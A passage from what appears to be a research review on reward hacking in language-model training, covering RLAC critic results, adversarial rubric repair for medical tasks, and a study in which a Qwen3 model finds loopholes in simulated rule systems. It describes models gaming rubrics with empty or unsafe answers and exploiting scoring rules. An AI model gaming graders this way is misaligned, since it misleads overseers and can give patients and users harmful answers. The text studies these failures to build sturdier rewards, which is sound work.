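| Separate model that predicts quality | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

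RLAC did slightly better than checking every fact, with less than a fifth of the checks. However, FactScore, a tool that compares claims with Wikipedia, was the validator in training and also produced the test results. If it wrongly accepts certain claims, the generator could learn to make them, and the test would count them as correct.

The programming results are more independent, and the gains are smaller. RLAC raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 50.8 to 53.2 and another's from 55.1 to 56.6. Ordinary training on test results reached 52.3 and 55.9, using about eleven times as many problems.

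A reliable validator was essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote slightly less accurate biographies after training than before.

The case for training the critic is weaker. The share of correct facts was 0.825 with a frozen critic and 0.817 with a trained one. Wu and colleagues call the frozen critic's result superficial because the model wrote fewer facts, and correct ones fell from 19.6 to 17.8. But incorrect ones also fell, from 12.1 to 3.8, and writing fewer facts is reasonable for a model that often gets them wrong. The programming experiments support training the critic more strongly. As the generator adapted, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34%, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

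RLAC gives no reward for an unfounded criticism, but it rewards a trivial one as much as a serious one. The method also needs a validator that can check each criticism. A validator can look up a birth date or run a test case, but it would be much harder to build one that could decide whether a doctor's letter leaves out something important.

### Repairing a rubric before training on it

A rubric breaks such a judgment into smaller criteria, but a careless one is easy to exploit. If a criterion asks only that an answer mention kidney function, a model can earn the points by naming the topic and saying nothing useful about it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, try to find such loopholes before the solver does. Their proposer writes medical tasks along with the rubrics for grading them. Each rubric then goes through a test:

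1. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible.
2. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. A judge scores both. In general, the rubric passes if the honest answer wins by at least 0.20.
4. If it fails, the model rewrites the task and the rubric, and the adversary attacks again. The rewrite replaces the original only if it reduces the useless answer's lead.

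Every task goes into training after at most two rounds of repair, even if its rubric still fails. Repairs continue during training whenever a rubric gives the higher score to the answer that a referee, without seeing the rubric, considers worse. A new criterion is kept only if it scores the better of the two answers higher. The instructions for writing later tasks and rubrics also draw on the exploits.

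In one task, the solver had to weigh stroke prevention against the risk of more bleeding for an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and a history of falls and bleeding. The first rubric didn't penalize answers that understated the patient's stroke risk by a point, or that recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without the test results needed to justify it. After a repair added criteria for both errors, the average reward for the solver's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

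Dai and colleagues tested the trained models on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks for which physicians wrote both the questions and the rubrics. The results below are for a 9-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Tasks and rubrics from fixed instructions | 0.424 |
| Instructions adapt during training, with no adversary | 0.506 |
| Instructions adapt, with adversary and repair | 0.533 |

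The full method gained 10.9 points over the fixed instructions, but the adversary and repairs account for only 2.7 of them. Nearly all the improvement was in writing tasks such as discharge summaries, where the score rose from 0.199 to 0.590. Consultation and research tasks gained half a point each. A 27-billion-parameter model gained more evenly across tasks. Its score on finance and legal tasks it hadn't trained for also rose from 0.189 to 0.255, compared with about 0.20 for training with fixed instructions.

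The expert rubrics are a good held-out measure, and the gains held when GPT-5.4, which was not the training judge, regraded the answers. But GPT-5.4 is also a language model, and an answer that gets an undeserved high grade from one model can get one from another, so grades from physicians would be stronger evidence.

### Does repair converge?

Before repair, a deliberately useless answer outscored the honest one by 0.43 on average. In the rewrites that Dai and colleagues adopted, its lead fell to 0.01. That is a large improvement, but the useless answer still scored about as well as the honest one, and passing the test requires it to score 0.20 lower. The drop also overstates how well the method works, because they kept only rewrites that had reduced the lead in a fresh test. After the first patch during training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

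The adversary also looks for only one kind of exploit. Its instructions forbid it to invent facts, so its answers are empty rather than wrong. But when Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 exploits that the solver produced, the largest group, about a third, were answers with wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. Only the repairs made during training, which use the solver's own answers, can address these exploits.

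Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran a similar contest for much longer. They built 72 simulated rule systems for areas such as airline ticketing and drug patents. A Qwen3 model read the rules and the scoring system, then wrote a plan to score well. Gemini 3 Flash worked out the plan's consequences and scored it. After each round, a language model turned every successful loophole into a new rule, and later plans that broke the new rules earned nothing.

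The Qwen3 model found many loopholes without being told to look for them. In the airline simulation, it recommended buying a cheaper ticket that connects at the real destination, skipping the last flight and taking only carry-on luggage. For 32 systems based on real regulations, the researchers had removed the amendments that closed known loopholes. The model's plans matched 61% of these amendments, compared with 43% for a version that saw the growing list of rules but didn't train. But on 20 fictional systems, sampling many plans from the untrained model found 61% of the planted loopholes, compared with 52% for the trained model.

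The researchers then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. Most runs reached their best scores early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Later plans often reused an earlier trick, adjusted to comply with the wording of the new rules. Liu and colleagues conclude that the cycle of loopholes and patches doesn't stabilize.

One reason is that their patches banned particular plans but left the scoring system unchanged, so the underlying trick still earned reward. Dai and colleagues warn in their instructions for rewriting rubrics that forbidding an exploit leaves in place the criteria that rewarded it. Their method therefore changes the criteria, which should make each repair more general. The adversary still usually found another exploit, much as new ring attacks kept beating KataGo after each round of defence.

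Neither study shows repair converging. However, an exploit matters for training only if it earns more than honest work and the solver is likely to find it, so counting exploits may be the wrong test. The rubric repairs helped by this standard because they removed most of the useless answer's advantage. It is unclear how long this would last, since the adversary follows written instructions and is never trained, unlike the one that beat KataGo.
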